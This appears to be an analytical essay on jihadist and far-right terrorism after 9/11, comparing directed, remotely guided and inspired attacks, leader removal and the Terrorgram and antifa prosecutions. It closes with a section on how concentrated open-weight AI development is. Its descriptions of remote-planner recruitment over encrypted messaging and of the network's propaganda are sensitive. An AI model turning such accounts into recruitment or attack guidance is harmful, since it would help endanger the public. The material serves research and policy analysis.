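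*Al-Qaida after 9/11* (Likuski 2026) uses the papers to study these mid-level leaders in Pakistan, who in practice ran the group when letters from bin Laden were slow or absent. According to her publisher, I.B. Tauris, she describes a "fading ability" to organize attacks abroad. She attributes this only partly to counter-terrorism, and also to the group's poor organization and the mistakes of individual leaders. Sageman put most of the decline down to outside pressure, but his estimate of al-Qaeda's strength was similar.

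Sageman's word "contained" therefore describes al-Qaeda Central in 2008 fairly well, but "neutralized operationally" is too strong, since the group was still training and supervising cells. Hoffman was right that its lieutenants were directing plots, but their letters make it hard to call the organization resurgent. He would have had a better case in 2005 or 2006, when similar lieutenants produced one attack that killed 52 people and came close to destroying several aircraft. A decade after Sageman's book, the Hudson Institute judged that the debate was still largely unresolved. By then, most of the directed attacks that worried European governments were coming from the Islamic State.

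### Attacks directed from Syria

Contact between bin Laden and the group in Iraq had apparently ceased by 2008, so their later split might have been predictable. In 2014 the group seized large parts of Iraq and Syria, renamed itself the Islamic State and declared a caliphate. Thousands of Europeans travelled there. Like al-Qaeda before it lost its territory in 2001, the group now had a place where its officers could meet, select and train volunteers and send some back.

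On 13 November 2015, Islamic State gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in Paris, at a concert hall, at cafés and outside a stadium. Most of the attackers had been in Syria, and the Islamic State had helped them return to Europe. Abdelhamid Abaaoud, a Belgian who had fought in Syria, led them on the ground. Surviving members of the same network killed 32 people in Brussels the following March. Both attacks count as directed under any of the tests that researchers had applied to al-Qaeda.

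Several of the attackers were also brothers or childhood friends from Brussels, as Sageman would have expected. Once again, friends had come to the organization together and it had decided what to do with them. Sageman had thought that such people would remain on their own, and most did while al-Qaeda lacked an accessible sanctuary. Crone and Harrow predicted that militants would seek out foreign groups again when they could reach them, which fits the years after 2013 very well, though the destination turned out to be Syria.

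### Remote planners

The Islamic State also used remote planners to guide people who had never left home. A remote planner is a member of the group, usually living in its territory, who works with an attacker abroad through online messages. Contact generally begins when a planner notices a sympathizer's posts or the sympathizer seeks out someone in the group. They move to a private, encrypted channel, where the planner can urge the sympathizer to attack instead of travelling, discuss targets and timing, put him in touch with others, and settle his doubts. The attacker may also send a pledge of allegiance, which lets the group claim the attack convincingly.

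Junaid Hussain, a British hacker who had moved to Syria, was among the best known of these planners. In May 2015 two men opened fire outside an exhibition of cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad in Garland, Texas, wounding a guard before the police killed them. The director of the FBI later said that one of the gunmen had exchanged 109 messages with a terrorist abroad that morning, and that his agents could not read them. In July 2016 two 19-year-olds murdered a priest in his church in Normandy. They lived in different parts of France and had met only days earlier, after making contact through the messaging service Telegram. Rachid Kassim, a French member of the Islamic State, was using Telegram to urge followers to attack.

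Islamic State members used the internet to give individuals attention and advice without either person crossing a border. Neither side in the 2008 debate had described this arrangement. Hoffman's directed plots ran through camps and personal meetings in Pakistan. Sageman gave the internet a large role, but mainly as a place where equals encouraged one another, and his "invisible hand" had no officer directing it. The four men in Sageman's 2009 survey who had dealt with al-Qaeda's allies online were early examples, but he had no separate category for them.

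Rauf and al-Somali's handler had used part of this method, supervising men by message after others had trained them in person. The Islamic State's planners left out the meeting and the camp. One planner could then have many potential attackers for little effort or money, and losing any one of them did the group almost no harm. But an attacker with no training was usually limited to a simple weapon, as Kenney's distinction between technical knowledge and practical skill would suggest. A planner who never meets a recruit also cannot easily tell whether the recruit is an undercover officer, and each message leaves a trace that police can find if they get hold of the telephone.

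Of the four things that leaders supply, a remote planner offers personal inspiration and some strategy. He may come close to giving orders, although he can't enforce them, and he can offer very little training. A cell he advises is not leaderless in Beam's sense, which rules out any contact with a headquarters. It depends on him to the extent that it would not have acted without him. Outsiders find this hardest to judge, because a man who asks a planner for advice may already have decided to act.

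### Counting the types

The rules researchers use to classify attacks matter even more for the Islamic State's attacks than for al-Qaeda's. Under Crone and Harrow's training test, the Garland attack would count as autonomous, because an attacker guided only by messages has not attended a training camp. Under Jordán's rule, a tie reported by the police would make the attack linked to the organization. Determining whether the organization's leaders ordered it would require reading the messages, which the FBI could not do in the Garland case.

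Only one of the 25 attackers in Jenkins's American figures had come back from training abroad in order to attack, which rules out a Paris-style operation in nearly every case. But the figures do not separate people whom a planner had guided from people who had only watched the group's videos. The share of purely inspired attacks must be smaller than the share without foreign training, and we cannot tell from his figures by how much.

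Claims of responsibility do not reliably show that a group was involved in an attack. The Islamic State claimed the October 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, but the FBI found no connection. Pledges of allegiance are better evidence of motive, but anyone can post one without ever hearing back from the group.

The directed attacks in Paris and Brussels killed 162 people, and two men acting alone in Nice and Orlando killed 135. The Nice attacker killed 86 when he drove a lorry into a crowd in July 2016, and investigators found no sign that the Islamic State had directed him. The Orlando gunman, who pledged allegiance to the group during his attack, killed 49 with legally bought guns. These four attacks are among the deadliest, so they do not show the average harm of each type, but they do show that killing on a large scale did not require an organization. The Paris team did carry out several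 coordinated attacks in one night, and its network struck again in Brussels four months later, which neither lone attacker could have done.

### The threat in 2025 and 2026

Inspired attacks are now more common than directed ones in the West. Clarke and Broekaert (2026) write in *25 Years After 9/11* that there are "far more inspired plots than directed ones". They are summarizing a volume of essays on the jihadist movement and give no percentage, but the best-known recent attacks fit this pattern. On 1 January 2025 a man drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans and killed 14 people. The FBI said the Islamic State had inspired him and that he had acted alone. In December 2025 a father and son killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney. Australian police cited Islamic State ideology, and said later that month that they had no evidence of a wider cell or of anyone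 directing the pair.

Both statements came within weeks of the attacks, and the London bombings show how such early judgments can go wrong. Investigators may discover an encrypted conversation with a planner only after they gain access to a phone or capture the planner.

The Islamic State's Afghan branch, Khorasan Province, is the main exception in the record since 2024. American officials held it responsible for the March 2024 massacre at a Moscow concert hall, in which gunmen killed more than 140 people. Russian investigators said a coordinator abroad had instructed the gunmen through online messages. If that is accurate, the attack was remotely planned, and it was far deadlier than the guided attacks of 2015 and 2016. But Russia's account may be unreliable, because its government also tried to implicate Ukraine.

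Guidance from abroad has also appeared in plots that failed. Nasir Tawhedi, an Afghan living in Oklahoma, planned a shooting for the American election day in November 2024, and prosecutors said he had been in touch online with an Islamic State facilitator. They would have had difficulty proving his intentions without those exchanges, so plots with a remote planner may be overrepresented in court cases.

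Two contributors to Clarke and Broekaert's volume disagree about the movement in much the way Sageman and Hoffman did. Ali Soufan, a former FBI agent, argues in the preface that the strength of al-Qaeda and the Islamic State comes from the appeal of their story about a Western war on Islam, not from their leaders, money or territory. Zelin (2026) describes the Islamic State as a globally integrated organization, in which a General Directorate of Provinces and regional offices move money, expertise and plans for attacks abroad between theaters. He contrasts it with al-Qaeda's decentralized franchises of the 2000s.

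Soufan's view better explains the lone attackers in the West, while Zelin's explains how the organization survives elsewhere. Clarke and Broekaert give an example of the latter in al-Karrar, the Islamic State's office in Somalia. The group has only a few hundred fighters there, but the office funds affiliates across Africa and helped finance the 2021 bombing at Kabul airport. A count of attacks in the West would miss such an office, even though attacks elsewhere depend on it.

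Most of the fighting has also moved to sub-Saharan Africa, which now has more deaths from terrorism than any other region. American intelligence puts al-Qaeda's strength at 15,000 to 28,000, up from roughly 400 men in September 2001, and that of the Islamic State and its affiliates at 12,000 to 18,000. The Combating Terrorism Center's *The Global State of al-Qa`ida 24 Years After 9/11* reports that analysts widely see al-Qaeda as less of a threat abroad than the Islamic State, although al-Qaeda's branches in Somalia and the Sahel kill more people than the Islamic State's do there.

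Growth in Africa is weak evidence of danger in the West, since most of these fighters pursue local wars, though Clarke and Broekaert warn that local groups can turn to foreign targets. In its counter-terrorism strategy of May 2026, the United States government ranks jihadist groups second, behind drug cartels and criminal gangs, and concentrates on five that it judges able to attack the country. That ranking leaves out attackers who belong to no group, who are behind most of the recent plots in the West.

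bpb's *A Changing Threat*, published by Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, observes that for the first time the movement has gone through a long period without compelling leaders, even with the war in Gaza to mobilize supporters. Inspired attacks have continued all the same. Their continuation favors Sageman's belief that the cause could outlast its leading figures, though nobody can say how many more there would have been with another bin Laden.

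Officials also have to distinguish jihadist attacks from attacks that only resemble them. HSToday's *Frontline Watch* (2026) reports that an American indictment unsealed in May charges a senior figure in Kata'ib Hizballah, an Iraqi Shia militia tied to Iran. Prosecutors allege that he and his associates planned at least 18 attacks in Europe and two in Canada and claimed them under the name of a front group, Harakat Ashab al-Yamin al-Islamiya. If the allegations are true, counting these among the year's autonomous Islamist attacks would misidentify both the ideology behind them and the people who directed them.

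## Whether removing leaders works against a leaderless movement

Most jihadist attackers in the West now act without orders, after years in which governments killed or captured the men who gave the orders. If a movement has no leaders because governments removed them, then its scattered state is part of the damage and is not evidence that leaderless movements are immune to decapitation.

### How al-Qaeda came to scatter

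The best evidence on this comes from *Were Drone Strikes Effective?* (Loidolt, 2022), a study of the American drone campaign in Pakistan. Loidolt searched the Abbottabad papers for what al-Qaeda's leaders told one another during the strikes. He made a searchable archive of more than 25,000 documents, looked for leaders' names and words such as "drones" and "martyrdom", and repeated the search with each new name or term he found. This produced more than 400 documents, of which just over 250 were letters to, from or between senior leaders.

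He searched these for signs of trouble replacing the dead, slower work, weaker control, and a retreat from the tribal areas. He gave most weight to letters whose writers explicitly blamed the strikes. If a problem never came up in the letters, he assumed it did not exist. Much is missing from the papers, so this assumption may make al-Qaeda look sturdier than it was.

At first al-Qaeda replaced its losses easily. When a strike in January 2008 killed Abu Layth al-Libi, who helped manage its fighting in Afghanistan, his superiors had a clear succession plan. The unit for attacks abroad was weaker. Saleh al-Somali took it over in early 2008, after Abu Ubaydah al-Masri died of natural causes, and described himself as "not competent". Bin Laden came to agree and asked for a replacement in August 2009. Attiya Abd al-Rahman, one of his senior lieutenants, replied that he had no suitable person left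 because Rashid Rauf and another planner were dead.

A strike killed al-Somali that December, and his successors were no better. By late 2010 Attiya was running the unit himself in addition to a job he already found overwhelming, and bin Laden had rejected both candidates for organizing an attack inside the United States. In November Attiya complained of a "severe deficiency in cadres", although he also listed 14 men who might make future leaders. The strikes did most harm to the part of al-Qaeda that mattered most to Hoffman's case, since Rauf had guided the London bombers and al-Somali had sent the Manchester cell.

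The slowdown came later. In the spring of 2008, while Sageman and Hoffman were arguing about whether al-Qaeda had recovered, two senior al-Qaeda men wrote to bin Laden that conditions in Waziristan were good. Through 2009 the leaders met their allies and one another with few precautions. Then in April 2010 Zawahiri ordered a halt to meetings, and in October bin Laden told him to use one or two couriers at most, even if that delayed the work. Al-Qaeda's North African branch had asked in March whether to accept Mauritania's offer of a truce, and bin Laden still had not decided in October. By early 2011 Attiya was warning that his next letter might take two or three months.

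Loidolt found less evidence that the leaders lost control of their men. Some subordinates disobeyed them in 2010, but others had done so before the new restrictions, and al-Qaeda was also running short of money to pay people. That year the leaders still collected a ransom for a captive Afghan ambassador, sent 15 militants to attack Bagram air base in Afghanistan, and supervised a plot against oil tankers.

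The clearest evidence in the letters is about territory. In mid-2010 bin Laden still refused to send all newcomers elsewhere, because he needed them to replace the dead. To keep his men alive, he ordered them in January 2011 to abandon the tribal areas, where al-Qaeda trained people, and disperse through Pakistan and Afghanistan so that American surveillance could no longer concentrate on them. Attiya moved a number of families out, but some of the men said they would rather die than risk arrest.

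Loidolt's evidence stops in May 2011, and it concerns one unusually well-funded campaign whose effects took years to appear. Studies that compare many groups disagree. As Loidolt notes, Patrick Johnston and Bryan Price found that killing leaders works, while Jenna Jordan found that it often does not. Still, his study casts doubt on the common inference that attacking leaders is pointless when militants are scattered, because attacks on leaders had helped to scatter the militants seen in 2011.

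Some leaderless militants, including many lone attackers, never had central leaders. They are the harder test of the claim that leaderless movements are immune to the removal of leaders, because a government can remove only the people who influence or help them.

### Al-Awlaki after his death

Anwar al-Awlaki, a cleric born in New Mexico, influenced many of them. He preached in American mosques, moved to Yemen, and recorded lectures in colloquial English that persuaded listeners in the West that fighting was a religious duty. He also joined al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen and, according to American prosecutors, helped prepare the man who tried to bring down the airliner over Detroit. In September 2011, an American drone strike killed him and Samir Khan, who edited the magazine *Inspire*.

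The strike ended al-Awlaki's part in planning attacks, but anybody could still copy his recorded lectures, and people kept listening to them. The brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon in April 2013, killing three people, had followed his lectures and used instructions from *Inspire*. One of the couple who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015 had studied the recordings years earlier with a friend.

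After al-Awlaki's death in 2011, his followers could no longer ask him whether a particular killing was permissible, and he could not comment on new wars. Nidal Hasan, the army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009, had written to him repeatedly before the attack. But al-Awlaki's death also made him a martyr to his admirers, and it is impossible to say whether he would have inspired more attackers or fewer had he lived. Some of those who cited him might have found another preacher.

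YouTube left most of his lectures online until late 2017, six years after the drone strike. Removing them did not delete the copies people had already saved, but it made a curious teenager less likely to find the lectures by accident.

### The Terrorgram prosecutions

Governments went after the publishers of a network called Terrorgram while they were still at work. The network began in the late 2010s as a loose collection of hundreds of channels and chat groups on the messaging service Telegram. According to *Dismantling digital terror* (2025), published by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London think tank, Terrorgram's organizers circulated weapons manuals, lists of possible victims, and pictures celebrating white supremacist killers as "saints". They were accelerationists, who hope that violence will hasten the collapse of society.

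In early 2021 Telegram banned dozens of these channels. The organizers gave up trying to maintain hundreds of channels, and a few senior figures formed the Terrorgram Collective, which concentrated on long digital magazines and audiobooks of killers' manifestos. The bans thus made the network depend on a handful of people, whereas drone strikes had made al-Qaeda disperse. In 2022 police arrested one leader, and another learned that he was under investigation. Two Americans, Dallas Humber and Matthew Allison, took over. ISD considers them skilled propagandists but poor organizers, and thinks nothing the network produced after October 2022 matched its earlier influence.

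The Justice Department's *Leader of Transnational Terrorist Group Sentenced to 30 Years in Prison* describes the Collective as giving followers technical, inspirational and operational guidance, besides publishing. It attributes three attacks to people the Collective led: a shooting that killed two people at a gay bar in Bratislava, another that killed four at two schools in Aracruz, Brazil, and the stabbing of five people outside a mosque in Eskişehir, Turkey. The Bratislava gunman had spent three years on Terrorgram and often talked with Humber online, and she praised the attack within an hour, according to Madsen (2026), in *Terrorgram's 'Main Voice'*. By the usual tests his attack was affiliated, though he might have passed for a lone attacker. ISD also found large channels that Terrorgram supporters apparently ran under other names, using automated accounts to synchronize their posts.

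American agents arrested Humber and Allison in September 2024. Humber pleaded guilty, and in December 2025 a judge sentenced her to 30 years in prison. Allison has pleaded not guilty, and his case was still open in July 2026. The Justice Department has also charged a third American, Noah Lamb, with helping to make a list of officials and others to assassinate. In April 2026 a Danish court convicted Jérémy Meilhac, who had made and spread the Collective's propaganda, and sentenced him to six years. He has appealed. A witness from Europol, the European police agency, told the court that Meilhac became the network's "main voice" after the American arrests.

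The arrests greatly reduced Terrorgram's output. ISD found that posts from neo-Nazi accelerationist accounts fell by nearly 72 percent between August and November 2024. The Europol witness said that Terrorgram's own activity fell by 70 percent after the American arrests, and almost to zero after police arrested Meilhac.

But French authorities had also arrested Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, in August 2024, and the company then began to ban illicit channels more often. We can't use the figures for that autumn to separate the effect of losing two leaders from the effect of the change in the platform. Meilhac's arrest is better evidence that individuals mattered, though activity had already fallen a lot by then.

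These figures also cover only what people posted on Telegram. Supporters have been trying to move to other services, which ISD thinks are harder to use. Raw Story's *'Ruthless neo-Nazi terrorist' grooms new attackers from inside jail* (2025) reports that, according to the US government, Humber kept in touch with followers from jail by letter, telephone and video call. People are still reading the old material. Teenagers who carried out school shootings in the United States in December 2024 and January 2025 cited Terrorgram's publications or its attackers, and Madsen reports that the manifesto of the people who attacked a mosque in San Diego drew on them too.

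The prosecutions have hardly touched a wider circle of sympathizers. *Strobl schlägt Alarm*, in the Stuttgarter Nachrichten, describes a study that found hundreds of young Germans in contact with one another in a "Terrorgram scene". In that article, the name refers to a loose mix of chats, and *Inside Terrorgram* also treats the network as wider than the Collective. After police broke up the Collective, its sympathizers remained but had less new material to read.

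Arrests have done much less damage to a network called 764, whose members blackmail children into hurting themselves on camera. Its founder, a Texas teenager, is serving 80 years in prison, but the network splintered and kept growing, according to The Cipher Brief. The FBI has more than 300 active investigations. Arrests connected to such groups rose by nearly 500 percent in 2025, though that figure partly reflects police effort.

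The difference is probably due to the work involved. Terrorgram needed people who could write, design and translate, and who were willing to be online at all hours. Each member of 764 gains status by personally abusing victims, and doesn't need a gifted propagandist to show him how. The comparison is imperfect because 764 has little or no political aim. The EU's counter-terrorism coordinator, quoted in The Week, sees such violence mainly as a way to gain status online. Still, the comparison suggests that arresting leaders works best where they do something that few of their followers could do.

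### Designating antifa

Unlike the Terrorgram prosecutions, which charged named people, the American government's action against antifa was aimed at a whole movement. Antifa, short for "anti-fascist", is a label for militant opponents of the far right, some of whom use violence. In September 2025 President Trump signed an order that called it a domestic terrorist organization and told federal agencies to investigate and disrupt illegal activity associated with it. HSToday's *The Left-Wing Threat* describes the order as "purporting to designate" antifa. This caution has a legal basis, because Congress authorized a list of foreign terrorist organizations and made it a crime to support them, but no equivalent list exists for domestic groups.

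Pam Bondi, as attorney general, called antifa a terrorist organization that Democratic-led cities had allowed to flourish, and the FBI's director, Kash Patel, promised to break up the networks behind such violence and disrupt their funding. Supporters of the order can point to local groups with names and websites, such as Rose City Antifa in Portland. They can also argue that keeping no membership list should not let a movement escape the law, as Beam hoped it would.

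Critics answer that antifa is an ideology, with no organized leadership or membership, and that holding an ideology is not a crime. If nobody can say who belongs, investigators have to infer membership from opinions, clothes or attendance at protests, and the First Amendment protects much of that. Critics can add that the police can already use ordinary criminal law against anyone who commits violence.

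The Prairieland case is relevant to both sides. On 4 July 2025 a group set off fireworks and vandalized property at an immigration detention center in Alvarado, Texas, and one of them shot a police officer in the neck. The officer recovered. Prosecutors called the group an antifa cell and brought terrorism charges weeks after the president's order. A jury found eight of the nine defendants guilty of providing material support to terrorists, according to CBS News' *Jury finds defendants guilty of terrorism-related charges*. On 23 June 2026 a judge sentenced Benjamin Song, whom prosecutors called the ringleader, to 100 years. The Washington Examiner's *Texas antifa cell ringleader sentenced to 100 years in federal prison* (2026) calls this the first federal case with terrorism-related charges against antifa operatives.

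Bondi treated the verdict as a step towards dismantling antifa, while the defendants' supporters said the group had come to protest and the government had overcharged them to send a message. The verdict establishes that this group committed serious crimes together, but leaves open whether antifa is one organization. The material-support charge covers help with particular violent crimes, whether or not the government has designated anyone as a terrorist organization, so prosecutors did not need to prove that a national antifa exists. Song's supposed role as ringleader also makes the group an odd example of a leaderless movement.

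The U.S. government has picked more definite targets abroad. In November 2025 the State Department announced it would put four European groups, including Germany's Antifa Ost, on its list of foreign terrorist organizations. In August 2026 it imposed sanctions on Autistici/Inventati, an Italian collective that hosts websites and provides encrypted communications. *Feds announce they'll 'crush' bizarre far-left tech terror 'collective'* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet The Blaze, reports the department's allegation that Rose City Antifa used a site hosted there to publish immigration agents' personal details and incite attacks on them. Unlike an ideology, a web host has servers and administrators that a government can act against. But sanctions on a host also affect its users, many of whom may have nothing to do with violence.

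It may become harder in any case to find far-left organizations to list. HSToday analyzed 556 far-left cases from a database of people who radicalized in the United States. Lone offenders made up 9.6 percent of the cases before 2015 and 44 percent of those from 2015 to 2022. Among cases with information on recruitment, the share with signs of active recruitment fell from 28.8 to 3.2 percent. Of the 234 later cases, 100 were from 2020, but the share of lone offenders still rose when that year was left out. Lone offenders were not necessarily isolated, and the internet played some part in nearly all the later cases with information on its role.

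The Terrorgram Collective raises the same difficulty over membership as antifa. It had a name, publications and known editors, and the United States named three leaders when it sanctioned the group in January 2025. But nobody formally joined, and ISD asks at what point a reader of its material becomes a member. Britain had banned the Collective in April 2024, and both measures came well after its peak. Police in several countries made many of their arrests without relying on any ban.

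The Danish court drew a similar line between speech and support. Meilhac said he was only spreading news and that the case was an attack on his freedom of expression. The judges decided he had been making propaganda for a terrorist network. In the United States, where the law protects more extreme speech, prosecutors charged Humber with soliciting particular crimes. Her guilty plea meant they did not have to defend that theory at trial.

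### Which premises hold

A movement without a commander has nobody whose death or arrest would end its attacks. The first premise of the immunity claim, that attackers choose their own targets and timing, is therefore sound for people who act alone but weaker for those who only appear to. The Bratislava gunman talked with someone for years, and an arrest that ended the conversation might have changed what he did, though this can't be proved.

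The second premise is that attackers can find skills, money and weapons for themselves. This holds better for guns than for bombs, so closing camps or killing instructors still hampers would-be bomb-makers. Arrests cannot remove a manual from circulation once thousands of people have saved it, but people learn much less well from a manual than from an instructor.

The third premise, that the cause keeps attracting recruits after its founders are gone, has the most evidence. But part of what Terrorgram offered its followers depended on living people. Meilhac made "saint cards", resembling collectible trading cards, from details about killers that Humber sent him. A young man who hopes to become a saint relies on someone to make his card and an audience to admire it. Arresting the people who provide this recognition removes some of the reward, and the books left behind cannot replace it.

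The fourth premise, that capturing one member reveals little about the rest, holds for someone who reads old texts and tells nobody. It fails once followers write to the people who publish, because their messages connect strangers in different countries to the same few accounts. Anyone who gets into a publisher's devices can then find followers who have never heard of one another.

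## Who makes open AI models, and how concentrated the work is

Terrorgram's readers could keep copying its manuals after the arrests, but few people were left to write new ones. Similarly, anyone with a good internet connection can copy a published AI model, but only a small number of organizations can train a strong one from scratch. Whether open AI development is leaderless, and so whether the immunity argument could apply to it, depends on whether one looks at copying or training.

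A language model consists of parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The developer of an open-weight model publishes these numbers, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. The Open Source Initiative, which defines open-source software, calls a model open source only if the developer also gives "sufficiently detailed information" about the training data. Someone who has only the weights can adapt the model but cannot train it again from the beginning, because the developer has not disclosed what went into it, and this makes it harder for others to take over the work.

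Fully open models make up a shrinking share of downloads. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Models whose training data is available accounted for 79 percent of downloads in 2022 and about 39 percent in 2025, when models without such data overtook them for the first time. Developers also increasingly require users to accept conditions before downloading, as Meta does with its Llama models.

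A base model is one that a developer has trained from scratch. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it better at legal questions or at drawing in a certain style. People with little computing power can instead train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that leaves the original model unchanged.

Open development has four layers: training base models, hosting and distributing them, modifying them, and maintaining the software that the other three need. A hobbyist can modify a model at home, but training a base model takes a great deal of money.

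### Companies that train base models

According to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the strongest open-weight model in December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Amazon's Ergo was the strongest from the United States. Other prominent makers include DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models) and Z.ai in China, Mistral in France, and the American chip company Nvidia. According to Interconnects, a newsletter by the researcher Nathan Lambert, the market for open models is far more crowded than the one for closed models, which had four substantial providers, and adoption of open models is "brutally concentrated" as a result.

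Training a competitive model is expensive, though the computation needed to reach any given level of ability has fallen. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, took 4.2 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. That is about a fifth of its estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, yet DeepSeek-V3.2 scores far higher on Epoch AI's capabilities index. More organizations can therefore probably now match the best models of three years ago, but few can keep up with the newest ones.

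Two releases in late 2026 suggest how replaceable a leading maker of open models is. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models, published a new version of its index. The best models with public weights scored 32, and the best closed model scored 58. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, and the company raised the best open score by 14 points when it released the model's weights on 4 November. On 1 December Amazon published Ergo, which Raschka places about three months behind Kimi on a related scale. If Moonshot had kept its weights private, users of open models would have waited about four more weeks for a model of roughly that strength.

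This kind of replacement works only while several companies choose to publish their models. Alibaba released the weights of a large Qwen model in July 2025, but Epoch AI's table lists its Qwen3-Max of September 2025 and Qwen 3.6 Plus of spring 2026 as available only through the company's own service. The table lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, the same way. A company can stop publishing its best models without breaking any agreement with the people who built on the earlier ones.

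### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was eight points on its capabilities index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An October 2025 estimate of the lag was about three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a lag of six to seven months for cyberattack and defense skills, measured in October 2026 with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

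Raschka measures an open model's lag as the number of days between a publicly available closed model first reaching the same score and the open model's weights becoming public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on release, since it matched Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from Anthropic. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed without a better open model. Ergo was 177 days behind. Earlier releases had similar lags, from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

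The real gap may be larger. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that most of it used private questions or answers, the gap between the best closed and open models grew from 3 points to 12. Open models may have learned from public tests, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, also found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it notes that testers often run Chinese models through outside providers to protect their private questions, and faulty setups at those providers could make the models look worse than they are.

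The new index also changed several of its subjects, so its points are not equivalent to points on the old one. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among all models, including closed ones, on one of the index's nine tests, which covers work in a computer terminal. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported in November that the gap had narrowed, citing a financial research test on which Kimi beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Most estimates of the lag fall between two and seven months, depending on the task.

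### One site for most of the sharing

Hugging Face distributes the work of nearly all these makers. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy the company for $12.93 billion. Nvidia says more than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models, and more than 200,000 companies use it too. The sale is expected to close in the first half of 2027, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, which also reports that US Justice Department officials have asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI.

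Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face open to everyone and not to require developers to use Nvidia technology. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) raises the possibility that Nvidia will still steer developers towards its own products. Jensen Huang, a strong advocate of open models, made the promise, but he resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reports that developers wondered whether his successor would keep to the same policy. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said his company would go on supporting open AI whoever led Nvidia.

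Anyone who has downloaded a model can post it elsewhere if its license allows, but serving the files to the public costs money. Moonshot's older Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, so a copy takes up a terabyte even at one byte per parameter, and a thousand downloads would mean a petabyte of traffic. A new host would also start without the search tools, discussion pages and download records that help people choose among millions of models. Many companies could offer storage, but gathering the same users in one place would take any of them years.

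### What the download records show

Longpre and colleagues, four of whom worked at Hugging Face, used the site's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025 to measure how concentrated open development is. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models and 97.6 percent of all downloads. Human annotators examined 2,875 of the most popular models for details such as size and training data.

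Download counts can overstate the use of old models because some software keeps fetching a model automatically long after people have stopped using it. For many of its results, the study therefore counted a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. It then applied two measures that economists use for markets. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squared market shares of all developers. It would be 1 if one developer had every download and 0.1 if ten developers had a tenth each. The Gini coefficient measures how far the whole distribution departs from equal shares, so it gives more weight to the many small developers who barely affect the first index.

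Downloads became much less concentrated after late 2022, but concentration began to rise again in 2025. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 percent of downloads. The release of Stable Diffusion, an open model that makes images from text, then drew in thousands of people who trained it to produce particular styles. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20 percent to more than half, even when modified models are credited to the makers of the originals. In 2025, DeepSeek and Qwen together took 14 percent of downloads of recent models, and China's share of these downloads, 17.1 percent, passed that of the United States for the first time.

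The largest account in the last year of the data was lmstudio-community, with 16.4 percent of downloads, ahead of DeepSeek and Qwen. It converts other developers' models so that they run well on personal computers. Accounts like this mostly use quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer digits and makes the model smaller, with some loss of quality. Lmstudio-community and two similar groups, comfy and mlx-community, together had more than a fifth of downloads. These groups depend on others to train the models, but their own work is comparatively simple, and another group could redo it as long as the original weights were still available.

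Download shares also give a poor picture of who can build the most capable models. The average model downloaded in 2025 had 20.8 billion parameters, but the median had 406 million, which is small enough for a modest computer. Most downloads are therefore of models that many people could have trained, and the broad spread of developers largely reflects these smaller models. Downloads can also understate use, because a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds one to the count. Longpre and colleagues think downloads are the best available proxy for use.

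Modifying existing models is the part of open AI development that comes closest to being leaderless. Unaffiliated users accounted for 39 percent of downloads in the annotated sample in 2025, up from 17 percent before 2023, while the companies' share fell from 69 to 37 percent. Nobody assigns these users their projects, and losing any one of them would hardly affect the rest. But the surge of 2022 and 2023 began with the release of Stable Diffusion, and these users depended on it for a model to adapt.

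*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) maps 1.86 million models on Hugging Face as family trees, linking each fine-tuned model to the model it was built from. The families range from tiny to enormous. Models in the same family resemble one another, but descendants tend to support fewer languages than their ancestors and have shorter, more standardized documentation.

Surprisingly, licenses tend to shift from restrictive commercial terms to permissive ones between base models and their descendants. Some descendants may be violating their parents' terms. If so, a base model's maker can shape thousands of later models through what it publishes but has little control over what people do with them, like a writer whose readers choose which of his ideas to act on.

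### Tools that everyone shares

Developers train, modify and run these models with a few shared software packages. *Exploring the Carbon Footprint of Hugging Face's ML Models* (2023) found that PyTorch, a library for building and training neural networks that Meta originally developed, was the most widely used on Hugging Face. Hugging Face maintains another package, called Transformers. Anyone can copy and continue developing the code of both for free, so no owner could withdraw existing versions. If the current maintainers stopped work, it would be harder to find enough skilled people to repair the code and adapt it to each new model and chip.

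In December 2025 Nvidia also bought SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers, and some AI specialists worried about keeping their access. Nvidia has promised that the software will stay open, but NDTV reports that the Justice Department has looked into this purchase too. If the Hugging Face sale goes through, Nvidia will sell the largest share of AI chips, train its own open models, own the main site for sharing everyone's models, and employ the people who maintain some of the open-source software. It could then make some projects much easier than others, though it could not order anyone to build a particular model.

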